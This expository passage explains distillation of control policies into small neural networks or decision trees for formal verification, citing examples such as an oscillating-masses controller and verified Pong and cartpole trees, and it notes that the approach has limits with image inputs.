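In *distillation*, an engineer trains a small policy, the student, to imitate a large one, the teacher, and the machine then runs the student instead of the teacher. The engineer chooses the student's size, so it can be small enough for a complete region list.

For low-dimensional plants, a student can be very small. Karg and Lucia's network for the two oscillating masses has six layers of six neurons and takes up 1.9 kilobytes, compared with 692 kilobytes for the exact table of 2,317 regions. On average, it takes 1.5% longer than the table to bring the masses to rest, while a single-layer network with slightly more memory takes 12.5% longer. The deep network has 36 neurons and four inputs, well within the size of the networks that Sosnin and Tsay checked.

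The student can also be a decision tree. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trained decision trees to imitate neural network policies. A decision tree compares one input at a time with a fixed threshold, so it divides the states into boxes that can be listed directly from the tree. The paper proved that one tree never loses a toy version of Pong and that another stabilises a pole on a cart. Both trees performed as well as the networks they imitated.

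A proof about the student does not apply to the teacher, however closely the two agree in tests. If the student performs too poorly to use on its own, it can still serve as the verified backup for the teacher.

Distillation also does not solve the problem of image inputs. A small student policy needs a short list of inputs, such as the position and speed of the object to be grasped, and a vision network has to estimate them from images. The proof about the student then holds as long as the vision network's errors stay below a given bound, and that bound again comes from tests.
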